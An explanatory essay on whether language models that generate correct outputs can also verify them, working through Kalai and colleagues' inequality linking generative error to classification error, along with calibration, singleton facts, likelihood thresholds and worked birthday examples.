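# Does the ability to generate correct outputs imply the ability to verify them?

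## What it means to generate and what it means to verify

A generator is a system that produces candidate outputs, with or without a prompt. Language models are the main example, but programs that propose proofs and networks that draw faces also count. A verifier is a procedure that takes a candidate output and accepts or rejects it as correct. People who have a good generator usually want a verifier too, to discard bad answers before anyone relies on them or to pick the best of several attempts. Building a verifier from scratch takes labelled examples or expert time. An alternative is to derive it from the generator, on the reasoning that a system that is usually right must contain some way to distinguish right from wrong. Complexity theory and learning theory both have results on when this works. Some are positive and others negative, partly because "generate", "verify" and "imply" can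 each mean several things.

### A birthday question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the day and month of Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

If we ignore leap years and allow only one way of writing each date, a question about someone's birthday has 366 plausible replies: the 365 dates and "I don't know". The set of valid outputs, V, contains the true date and "I don't know". The set of errors, E, contains the other 364 dates. Gibberish and replies like "Tuesday" don't count as plausible, so they are in neither set. "I don't know" is valid even for Einstein, whose birthday is widely published, because a valid output has to be free of falsehood but not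 necessarily useful.

Most real outputs are less clear-cut than a date. A biography may contain twenty claims, some of them vague. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, deals with this by letting E be any set. Learning theory similarly studies how to sort pictures of dogs and cats without deciding how to label pictures that contain both.

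The generative error rate, err, is the probability that an output drawn from the generator is an error. Suppose a model, asked for someone's birthday, gives the correct date 30% of the time, "I don't know" 20% of the time, and a wrong date 50% of the time. Its err on that question is 0.5. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has an err of zero, but it contains no information about anybody's birthday. So a low error rate doesn't by itself guarantee that a useful verifier can be extracted from the model.

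A verifier for this question receives the person's name and a candidate reply. A perfect verifier accepts the true date and "I don't know" and rejects everything else. Someone with this verifier could also generate the answer by trying dates one at a time until one is accepted. Someone with a generator that always gives the true date could verify a candidate date by comparing it with the generator's output. With one right date and only 365 to choose from, perfect generation and perfect verification are roughly equivalent. This equivalence can fail when the generator is imperfect or there are too many candidates to try.

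### Finding a solution and checking one

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps is not efficient, since every extra symbol of input doubles the work. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find a solution that fast. Checking a completed Sudoku grid, for example, only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once and that the grid matches the printed clues. A puzzle with 50 blanks has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible fillings. Good solvers skip nearly all of them, but nobody knows a method that stays polynomial as the grids get larger. The P versus NP question is whether every problem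 in NP can be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find because the rules and the grid contain everything the check needs. Checking is not always easier, however. Someone who has never come across a person's birthday can't verify a proposed date by inspecting it, and extra computing time doesn't help because they lack the information.

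*Networks of Networks* (2024) reports an experiment of each type. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly factored products of two three-digit primes 3.7% of the time, but it was about 90% accurate at judging whether a proposed factorization was right, which takes one multiplication. In the second, models had to guess a number that an oracle had picked from a range such as 0 to 100, and adding a judge to check the guesses didn't help. Checking a birthday that never appeared in a model's training data is more like checking a guess at the oracle's number than checking a factorization.

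### Three things the question can mean

On the weakest reading, the ability to verify means only that the generator's probabilities define a classifier. Every generator gives each possible output some probability, even if nobody has calculated it. The classifier accepts outputs whose probability is above a chosen number, the likelihood threshold, and rejects the others. Kalai and colleagues use this sense when they write that any language model "implicitly answers" whether a candidate is valid. Bad generators have such a classifier too, and a theorem in the same work connects its mistakes to the generative error rate.

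A stronger reading is that someone can compute this classifier efficiently. That can fail even though the classifier exists, because producing an output and calculating its probability are different jobs. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, call a device for the calculation an "evaluator". They describe simple circuits of OR gates, with at most three inputs per gate, that turn random bits into an output almost at once. Calculating the probability of a given output of these circuits is #P-hard, which roughly means as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem when finding a single one may already be difficult. (The opposite can happen too: Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, presents distributions for which learning an evaluator is the feasible half.)

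Which side of this line a generator falls on depends on how it works. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, goes through the main families:

| Type of generator | How it produces an output | Can one calculate the output's probability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregressive model | One piece at a time, each conditional on the pieces before it | Yes, exactly |
| Normalizing flow | Passes random noise through an invertible function | Yes, exactly |
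| Variational autoencoder | Decodes a random hidden vector | Only a lower bound |
| Diffusion model | Removes noise step by step | Typically intractable |
| Generative adversarial network | Passes random noise through a network that has learned to fool another network | No |

Almost all language models are autoregressive, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words or word fragments that the model writes). Calculating this product takes little compute. The probability of an answer can be harder to calculate because a model can write the same answer in different ways. For example, the probability of a date is the sum over every way to write it, including "14 March" and "March 14". If a model reasons at length before it answers, the probability of the answer is also a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. One can estimate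 that sum by running the model many times, but calculating it exactly would take unreasonably long.

In the third reading, which is the one most people have in mind, the model gives the right verdict when asked. It can fail to do this even when the probabilities are easy to calculate and separate V from E well, because the probability of "yes" after "Is her birthday 14 March?" need not rise or fall with the probability of "14 March" after "When is her birthday?". In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) retrained models on a changed version of an invented fact, and the models then generated the new answer but still accepted the old one.

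In practice, the choice between these readings often depends on access to the model. Applying a likelihood threshold requires seeing the model's token probabilities. A user with only a chat window has to ask for verdicts or build a verifier from repeated answers.

### Where the wrong candidates come from

A verifier's accuracy depends heavily on which errors it is tested on. The Is-It-Valid test used by Kalai and colleagues contains equal proportions of valid examples and errors. It draws the errors uniformly at random from E, so each of the 364 wrong dates is equally likely. The choice of E also matters, because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

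A verifier that rejects most random errors can still accept the generator's own errors. Suppose a crude verifier's only information about Kalai's birthday is the season, so it accepts every autumn date. It rejects about three quarters of random wrong dates and all three of DeepSeek-V3's replies. But if it is paired with a generator that has the same information and always outputs an autumn date, it accepts every one of that generator's errors. The basic worry about deriving a verifier from a generator is that whatever caused the generator's errors will probably also cause the verifier to accept them. The most frequent errors are also the ones to which the generator gives high probability.

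Errors from another system may be easier to catch, as the three DeepSeek dates were for the seasonal rule, but two systems may not fail independently. Davidson and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google for past closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index. Both families were right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. A verifier can also do well on errors from one source and badly on errors from another, so researchers sometimes test both. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small models judge their own solutions to mathematics problems and those of a separate DeepSeek model.

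The hardest errors to catch are those that someone, or some training process, has chosen to deceive the verifier. Generative adversarial networks are designed to produce such errors. One network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real, and training adjusts the generator to raise that estimate for its fakes. If the generator matched the real images perfectly, Tewari notes, the best possible discriminator would output one half for every image. An "error" here is only a synthetic image, so the parallel with a false birthday is loose. But the same pressure probably appears whenever people train a generator on a verifier's approval or keep drawing outputs until one passes.

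### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

Suppose that a verifier receives 1,000 dates, each offered as somebody's birthday, and that 200 of them are right.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True date | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong date | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The false positive rate is the share of invalid outputs that the verifier accepts, here 80 out of 800, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of valid outputs that it rejects, 20 out of 200, also 10%. The base rate is the share of candidates that are valid, 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

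The verifier is right 90% of the time, but 80 of the 260 dates it accepts (31%) are wrong. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checks 500 true dates and 500 wrong ones, it accepts 450 of the true dates and 50 of the wrong ones, so only 10% of the accepted dates are wrong. So when most of what the generator produces is wrong, many of the answers a verifier accepts can be wrong even if it scores well on an evenly balanced test such as Is-It-Valid.

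Accuracy also overstates a verifier's skill when one class is much larger. Rejecting all 1,000 dates in the table would be right 80% of the time. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of always predicting the more common class. The verifier then scores 10 percentage points on the dates in the table and 40 on the balanced set.

The factoring experiment shows how large the effect can get. GPT-4o accepted 97% of correct factorizations and rejected 90% of incorrect ones. *Networks of Networks* calls these rates completeness and soundness, terms borrowed from complexity theory. If GPT-4o checked 1,000 of its own attempts, of which about 37 are right, it would accept about 36 of the right ones and 96 of the wrong ones, so only 27% of the accepted factorizations would be correct. An accepted factorization would still be about seven times as likely to be correct as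 an attempt chosen at random. This calculation assumes that GPT-4o catches its own mistakes as reliably as it caught the ones in the test, which may be optimistic.

### Calibration

Some verifiers give a probability instead of a yes or a no, so it matters whether those probabilities match actual frequencies. In the standard example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. Kalai and colleagues take this definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid. They also mention weaker definitions, which require only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain, or that the two match on days when the forecast was above some threshold.

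Calibration is useful because it lets us predict a model's error rate from a confidence threshold. If a model is calibrated, about one in ten of the answers it gives a 90% chance of being right will be wrong. Language models tend to be roughly calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

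But a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model asked for a person's birthday could give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each date would be correct about as often as the model predicts, but no likelihood threshold could separate the true date from the other 364.

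## Turning a model's probabilities into a classifier of valid outputs

A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is useless for checking dates, because no likelihood threshold separates the true date from the others. It is also bad at generating them, since it gives a wrong date 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated in a fairly weak sense, its generative error rate is at least about twice the rate at which a particular likelihood threshold misclassifies outputs. They posted the result in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

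### The rule and the inequality

Let p(x) be the probability of an output x in the training data, and let p̂(x) be the probability that the model gives it. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, so p(x) is zero for every x in E, the set of errors. In the Is-It-Valid test, half of the items are valid outputs drawn from p, so common outputs appear more often than rare ones. The other half are drawn uniformly at random from E, so each error has a 1/|E| chance of being picked on each draw, where |E| is the number of errors.

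The classifier accepts x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. For a birthday the threshold is 1/364, about 0.27%, so a date passes if the model would output it more than once in 364 attempts on average. This threshold is low, but a model that is rarely wrong assigns little total probability to errors, so few of them can pass.

The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem is

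> err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid outputs. The calibration gap is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of outputs above the threshold, p̂(T) is the total probability the model gives to T, and p(T) is the probability of T in the data. If 94% of the model's outputs and 93% of the data are above the threshold, δ is 0.01.

### Why it holds

Half the test items are errors and half are valid, so err_iiv is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, and 2·err_iiv is their sum. Kalai and colleagues therefore only need to show that the two rates add up to at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which they do by treating outputs above and below the threshold separately.

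Above the threshold, the only mistakes are false positives. If the classifier accepts m errors, its false positive rate is m/|E|. Each of those errors has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model outputs one of them with a probability of at least m/|E|. The false positive rate is therefore at most the probability that the model outputs an error above the threshold.

The classifier's only mistakes on B, the set of outputs at or below the threshold, are false negatives. The data contain no errors, so the false negative rate is p(B), the share of the data that the classifier rejects. Every output is in either T or B, so if the model's and the data's probabilities of T differ by δ, their probabilities of B also differ by δ. This gives p(B) ≤ p̂(B) + δ. The model's probability p̂(B) is the sum of a valid part and an erroneous part. B contains at most |V| valid outputs, each with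 model probability at most 1/|E|, so the valid part is at most |V|/|E|. The erroneous part is the probability that the model outputs an error in B. The false negative rate is therefore at most the sum of that probability, |V|/|E| and δ.

Adding the two results finishes the proof, because err is the probability of an error from above the threshold plus the probability of an error from below it.

The argument does not depend on neural networks or on writing one word at a time. It also shows that the false positive rate on random errors is at most err for every model, however badly calibrated. The calibration gap therefore matters only for false negatives, and a miscalibrated model may reject too many valid outputs.

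### From a good generator to a good classifier

Rearranging the inequality gives err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ)/2. For example, if a model gets one person's birthday wrong 5% of the time, err is 0.05. With 364 possible errors and two valid replies, |V|/|E| is about 0.0055. If δ is 0.01, err_iiv is then at most about 0.033, so the classifier gets at least 96.7% of the Is-It-Valid test right. Building it takes no labeled examples.

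With a false positive rate of up to 5%, a classifier run on every date in the calendar could accept the true date and as many as 18 of the 364 wrong ones. Those 18 could be exactly the dates that the model outputs when it is wrong. A higher threshold would remove some of them, but the guarantee applies only to this threshold and to errors drawn at random.

The guarantee also depends on the calibration gap, δ. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, checks the inequality against several models that never err. One has learned the data distribution perfectly, so δ is zero and its probabilities make a nearly perfect classifier. Another always outputs "I don't know". Suppose that the data give the true date 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. The second model's classifier accepts only "I don't know",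 so it rejects 80% of the valid items and err_iiv is 0.4. δ is 0.8, because the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 and its probability in the data is 0.2. The right-hand side of the inequality is then slightly below zero, so the inequality holds for this model's error rate of zero but would also hold for any other error rate.

A model that repeats random examples from its training set doesn't err either. If the possible errors outnumber its training examples, its classifier accepts everything it has memorized and rejects every other valid output. In this case δ equals the share of the data that isn't in the training set. So an error rate near zero can come from knowledge, abstaining or memorization, but only knowledge gives a classifier that accepts new valid outputs.

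### From a hard classification problem to generative errors

Kalai and colleagues mainly use the inequality in the opposite direction. If no classifier can solve the Is-It-Valid problem, the one made from the model can't either, so a calibrated model must generate errors.

The model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is the extreme case. No date reaches 1/364, so its classifier rejects everything. If the data always give the true date, the false negative rate is 100%, the false positive rate is zero and err_iiv is one half. T is empty, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. Because the two are so close, the factor of 2 in the theorem can't be much larger.

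Classification can also fail because the model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The rule for counting letters is simple, but language models receive text as tokens, which can hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model or more computation when answering fixes that kind of error, but neither helps with a birthday that isn't in the training data.

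### The calibration gap

An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can estimate δ by sampling. They take a set of examples from the data and a set of outputs from the model, and compare the share of each set that the model gives a probability above the threshold. With 10,000 of each, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.7 percentage points. The examples should be ones the model hasn't trained on, because otherwise a model that had memorized its training set would appear to have no gap.

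The auditor also needs to know |E|, the number of plausible errors. For dates in a fixed format, this is 364. For biographies, nobody can count the plausible errors, so the exact threshold is unknown. The inequality still holds for the true |E|, but the auditor can't apply the classifier as stated and could at best check a range of thresholds.

There is a simple reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining. Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over examples drawn from the data. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually occurs. Now multiply the probability of every output in T by 1 + α, where α is a small number, and divide all the probabilities by 1 + α·p̂(T) so that they still add up to 1. As Horokh and Rizzo work out, the loss changes by

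> log(1 + α·p̂(T)) − p(T)·log(1 + α)

For small α this is about α·(p̂(T) − p(T)), so the slope of the loss at α = 0 is p̂(T) − p(T), which has magnitude δ. If the model puts 94% of its probability above the threshold and the data have 93% there, moving a little probability below the threshold reduces the loss. If the family of models is flexible enough to allow this adjustment, a model whose loss can still be reduced this way is not at a minimum.

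Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved a more general version. A predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its outputs can reduce its loss by much. Calibration therefore doesn't require finding the best possible model, which real training never does.

A language model writes token by token, so to make this adjustment, for example by lowering the total probability of every reply that means "Paris", it has to change the probabilities of its first token before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, predicted that models would be calibrated on the meaning of their answers only when they can tell in advance how likely they are to give each answer. To test this, they sampled many replies to each question, used another model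 to group those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

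Nakkiran and colleagues compared confidence in the top answer with accuracy, which is different from measuring δ. But their results suggest that the conversion from generator to classifier is best supported for base models giving short answers. Most people use models that have had further training and often reason at length. Those models may have a large δ even when their error rate is low, so one would have to measure δ before relying on the guarantee.

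### Adding prompts

So far the model has answered a single fixed question. In the general version, a prompt c comes from some distribution of prompts, and each prompt has its own valid replies V_c and errors E_c. Half the items in the test are prompts with a reply from the data, and the other half are prompts with a uniformly random error for that prompt. There is one threshold for all prompts, 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the number of errors for the prompt that has the fewest. The bound becomes

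> err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

The proof is the same, except that it averages over prompts. For a list of people's birthdays, the constants don't change, because each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies. The earlier figure of 0.033 becomes an average over the people on the list.

The constants get much worse when the prompts differ in their numbers of valid replies and errors. Suppose we add one true-or-false question to a million questions about birthdays. The new question has only one possible error, so the threshold becomes 1, and the classifier rejects every reply to every question because no probability exceeds 1. The fraction max|V_c|/min|E_c| becomes 2, which makes the bound vacuous no matter how rarely anyone asks the true-or-false question. A prompt with a huge number of valid replies, such as a request for a poem, also weakens the bound by raising max|V_c|.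 The obvious remedy is to group prompts with similar numbers of valid replies and errors, then apply the theorem to each group.

For questions with exactly one valid reply, where "I don't know" isn't an option, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound with no calibration term. If every question has at least C choices, there is some threshold for which

> err ≥ 2·(1 − 1/C)·err_iiv

The proof uses a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. A reply is accepted if its probability under the model is above the threshold, so its chance of being accepted equals that probability. A reply with probability 0.3, for example, is accepted 30% of the time. On average, the false negative rate is exactly err and the false positive rate is at most err/(C − 1). Some threshold must do at least as well as the average, so with four choices and an error rate of 15%, some threshold misclassifies at most 10% of the test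 items. The theorem doesn't identify that threshold, so finding it takes some labelled examples.

This version also covers a case with two choices. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Suppose one has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives "her" and "his" the same probabilities in both sentences. No threshold on those probabilities can separate valid endings from invalid ones better than chance, and the model gets at least half of the endings wrong.

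### Facts that appear once in the training data

Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts because no pattern connects one answer to another. In their model, each prompt has a correct answer chosen uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other prompt. In the data, the prompt is followed by that answer with some probability and by "I don't know" otherwise. A prompt is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

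The singleton rate is useful because it estimates the probability that the next example will be about a person whose birthday hasn't come up yet. Nobody can observe that probability directly. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate works because, if we remove one training example at random, its fact is missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of singletons is therefore the share of examples that would have been new.

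The next step is to work out how a classifier does on people whose birthdays never appeared. Their birthdays had no influence on training, so we can imagine drawing them after the model is finished. Suppose that the classifier accepts 73 of the 365 dates for some person. The true date is among them with probability 20%, so the classifier wrongly rejects it 80% of the time, and on average it wrongly accepts 20% of the other dates. The two rates add up to 100%, and they would do so for any number of accepted dates. So for these people 2·err_iiv is about 1, and over the whole test 2·err_iiv is at least roughly the singleton rate. Putting this into the main inequality gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

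> err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated base model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for sample size is large unless there is a lot of data. With δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples, there is no guarantee.

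This bound is close to the best possible for calibrated models in general, because Kalai and colleagues describe one that nearly achieves it. Their model memorizes every answer in the training data. For people whose answers are not in the data, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the data and otherwise guesses uniformly. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

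*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains an earlier form of the result, without prompts, "I don't know" responses or the Is-It-Valid test. It shows that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of "monofacts", facts that occur once in the training data. The main example is posts about lunch, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where, and why. If half of such posts occur only once, about half of the similar posts that a calibrated model generates should be false.

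They contrast this with references to books and articles. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear many times and the lower bound is close to zero. Models were still notorious for inventing references, which the theorem allows because it gives only a minimum. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, and they recommend looking references up in a database. A person can check a reference the same way, but can't look up what a stranger ate for lunch.

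### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appears in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word or entry from the one before it, on 10,000 statements, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory says that this share should be at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration. Miscalibration also rose in these models, so the false share can rise half as fast as the monofact rate without contradicting the theory.

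They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Fewer monofacts again meant fewer false statements. They also deliberately miscalibrated the smaller T5 model by repeating 5% of the examples ten times each late in training, on a dataset where about 28% of the facts were monofacts. False statements fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This fits the theory, because miscalibration lets a model have a lower error rate than the bound would otherwise allow.

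For both GPT-2 models, however, repeating examples reduced the number of false statements only at the start of training, by 8–10%, and increased it late in training. The theory doesn't explain this difference. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for publication.

Miao and Kearns's experiments are good evidence that rare facts lead to errors. They don't test the classifier, because they varied monofacts and miscalibration but didn't measure Is-It-Valid error.

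### Objections to the assumptions

Russ Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that Kalai and colleagues confuse generating fluent language with generating valid statements. Pretraining does teach a model to imitate text and doesn't reward truth as such, but the theorem doesn't assume otherwise. It assumes that all the training text is valid, so a perfect imitator would produce only valid outputs. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound still holds if the model can produce gibberish, provided that gibberish counts towards err. Error-free training data is unrealistic, and they answer that errors in the data should make models produce more errors. That is plausible, though they don't prove it.

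Unlike the main inequality, the singleton result assumes that the training data give no hint about the missing answers. Kalai and Vempala's version treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption makes scientific discovery practically impossible, since a discovery is a true statement that wasn't in the data. Kalai and Vempala had set aside "systematic" facts, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from rules. Uzunoglu and colleagues reply that discoveries are neither arbitrary nor systematic, because they often start as plausible guesses.

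In their revised theory, some unseen statements belong to a "frontier", where each statement's chance of being true lies between two fixed values. If that chance is one half, a model makes one discovery for every falsehood it generates there. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that more monofacts in the training data led to more discoveries. The result about singletons is therefore limited to facts like birthdays. The main inequality still holds, because it makes no assumption about which unseen statements are true. A verifier could also do better than chance on the frontier, because the training data contain hints about which statements there are true.

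*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on calibration. In its simplest example, a learner must choose between two models, and the training data are all true but don't overlap with what either model generates. Whichever model it chooses, the facts could be such that this model is always wrong and the other always right. The paper proves that learning becomes possible if the learner can output any distribution and already knows that the set of facts belongs to a family with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many examples it takes to learn a classifier. So in this setting too, avoiding errors on new outputs depends on whether the set of valid outputs is learnable.

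Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, any model that generates statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated, will with high probability generate some false ones. More training data doesn't prevent these errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

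This doesn't make errors inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that never makes errors because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know". On the questions it can answer, its probabilities separate valid replies from errors perfectly. On any other question, it gives the true answer a probability of zero, so a likelihood threshold rejects that answer as well as the wrong ones.

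## Raising the threshold, and the mistakes this does not catch

The classifier in the last section accepts any birthday the model gives a probability above 1/364. Someone who plans to act on the accepted answers will usually want a stricter rule. A higher threshold accepts fewer random errors but also rejects more valid outputs, and the proof of the original inequality shows by how much. But it may not catch any of the generator's own errors, because a generator can give a wrong answer as much probability as a right one.

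### The price of a higher threshold

Let the classifier accept x if p̂(x) is greater than k/|E|, where k is at least 1. Then

> false positive rate ≤ err/k
>
> false negative rate ≤ err + k·|V|/|E| + δ

with the calibration gap δ measured at the new threshold. Kalai and colleagues published only the case k = 1, but these bounds are a direct extension of their proof.

The steps are the same as before, but the threshold is now k/|E| instead of 1/|E|. Each accepted error has a model probability above k/|E|, so an error rate of err allows at most 1/k as many of them as before. A rejected valid output can have a probability of up to k/|E|, so the |V|/|E| term becomes k times as large.

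For the birthday model with 364 possible errors, two valid replies, an err of 0.05 and a δ of 0.01 at each threshold, the bounds are:

| k | Threshold | False positive rate, at most | Wrong dates accepted, at most | False negative rate, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.05 | 18 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.005 | 1 | 0.115 |
| 50 | 13.7% | 0.001 | 0 | 0.335 |

Raising k from 1 to 10 looks worthwhile, but raising it to 50 doesn't, at least for a single question. A model that is wrong 5% of the time can't assign any one wrong date a probability above 5%, so k = 19 already rejects every wrong date, and a higher threshold can only reject more valid replies. This argument fails for a list of people, because err is then an average. A model with an err of 5% could be wrong every time about one person in twenty.

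A high threshold may reject a valid reply that is more useful than the one it accepts. Suppose the data give someone's true date 10% of the time and "I don't know" 90% of the time, and the model matches these frequencies. At k = 50, the classifier accepts "I don't know" and rejects the date.

It's also important to measure δ again whenever the threshold changes. For example, a model that never errs might give the true date 95% of the time and "I don't know" 5% of the time, when the proportions in the data are 80% and 20%. Then δ is zero at a threshold of 1/364, where both replies pass, but 0.15 at a threshold of 13.7%, where only the date passes. Pretraining should keep δ small at every threshold, since the argument about rescaling probabilities applies to all of them, but measuring a small δ at one threshold doesn't establish that it is small at another.

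### Why free text is different

The term k·|V|/|E| is small for birthdays because there are only two valid replies. But for a request with a million valid replies and 100 million plausible errors, a perfect model might give each valid reply a probability of one in a million. The original threshold is one in 100 million, so every valid reply passes. At k = 100, the threshold rises to one in a million and the classifier rejects every valid reply, even though the model never makes a mistake.

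Length makes this worse. If a model gives each word of a correct twenty-word explanation a probability of 0.3, the whole explanation has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A wrong one-word answer with a probability of 1% is hundreds of millions of times more likely. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that generation probabilities reflect how likely the text is, not how likely it is to be correct.

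One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the replies with the same meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did by sampling. Another, used by Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, is to measure the entropy at each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They first collect the token entropies from answers that a person or another model has judged correct. For a new answer, they calculate the share of these reference entropies below the answer's average token entropy and the share below its highest, then combine the two shares into a score. They classify answers with a high score as hallucinations. An average doesn't shrink merely because the text is longer, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

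On ten models and eight question-answering datasets, this test beat other methods that need only one answer and its token probabilities, and did about as well as methods that sample several answers. Villani and colleagues also prove that both kinds of mistake become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. The proof treats token entropies as independent, which they acknowledge isn't strictly true. It also assumes that hallucinated text has higher average and maximum entropy than correct text. A false statement that the model generates with low entropy doesn't fit that assumption, so the test would probably accept it.

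### Two generators with the same error rate

Two hypothetical generators always answer with a date, and each always gives the correct birthday for 950 out of 1,000 people. For each of the other 50 people, the first generator puts all its probability on a single wrong date, while the second spreads it evenly over all 365 dates. The data always give the true date, and the threshold is 1/364.

| | All on one wrong date | Spread evenly |
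| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative error rate | 5.00% | 4.99% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 5% |
| False positive rate on random errors | 0.014% | 0% |
| Is-It-Valid misclassification rate | 2.51% | 2.50% |
| Calibration gap δ | 0.05 | 0 |
| Share of its own errors accepted | 100% | 0% |

The Is-It-Valid test barely distinguishes the two. It draws wrong dates at random, so it has only one chance in 364 of picking the particular wrong date that the first generator has learned. But if each generator answers once for every person, the first one's classifier accepts all 1,000 answers, including 50 wrong ones, while the second one's accepts only the 950 for which its generator has learned the date.

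Raising the threshold doesn't help the first generator, because its wrong dates have a probability of 1, just like its right ones. An auditor who measured δ would learn that about 5% of the answers were wrong, but not which ones.

A small δ at the original threshold isn't enough either. Suppose a third generator knows 900 birthdays and has narrowed each of the other 100 down to two dates, one of them correct, giving each date a probability of one half. It too is wrong 5% of the time, and its δ is zero at every threshold. It accepts all its own errors at a threshold of 1/364. Raising the threshold to one half makes it reject them all, along with the 50 or so answers it would have guessed correctly.

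The third generator is calibrated in Dawid's strict sense, like the weather forecaster described earlier. For any such model, at most a fraction 1 − t of the answers accepted at threshold t are wrong. This limit is 10% at t = 0.9, but at t = 1/364 it is 99.7%, which is practically useless. So a low error rate is enough to separate valid dates from random errors, but detecting the generator's own errors requires calibration and a threshold high enough for the limit to be useful.

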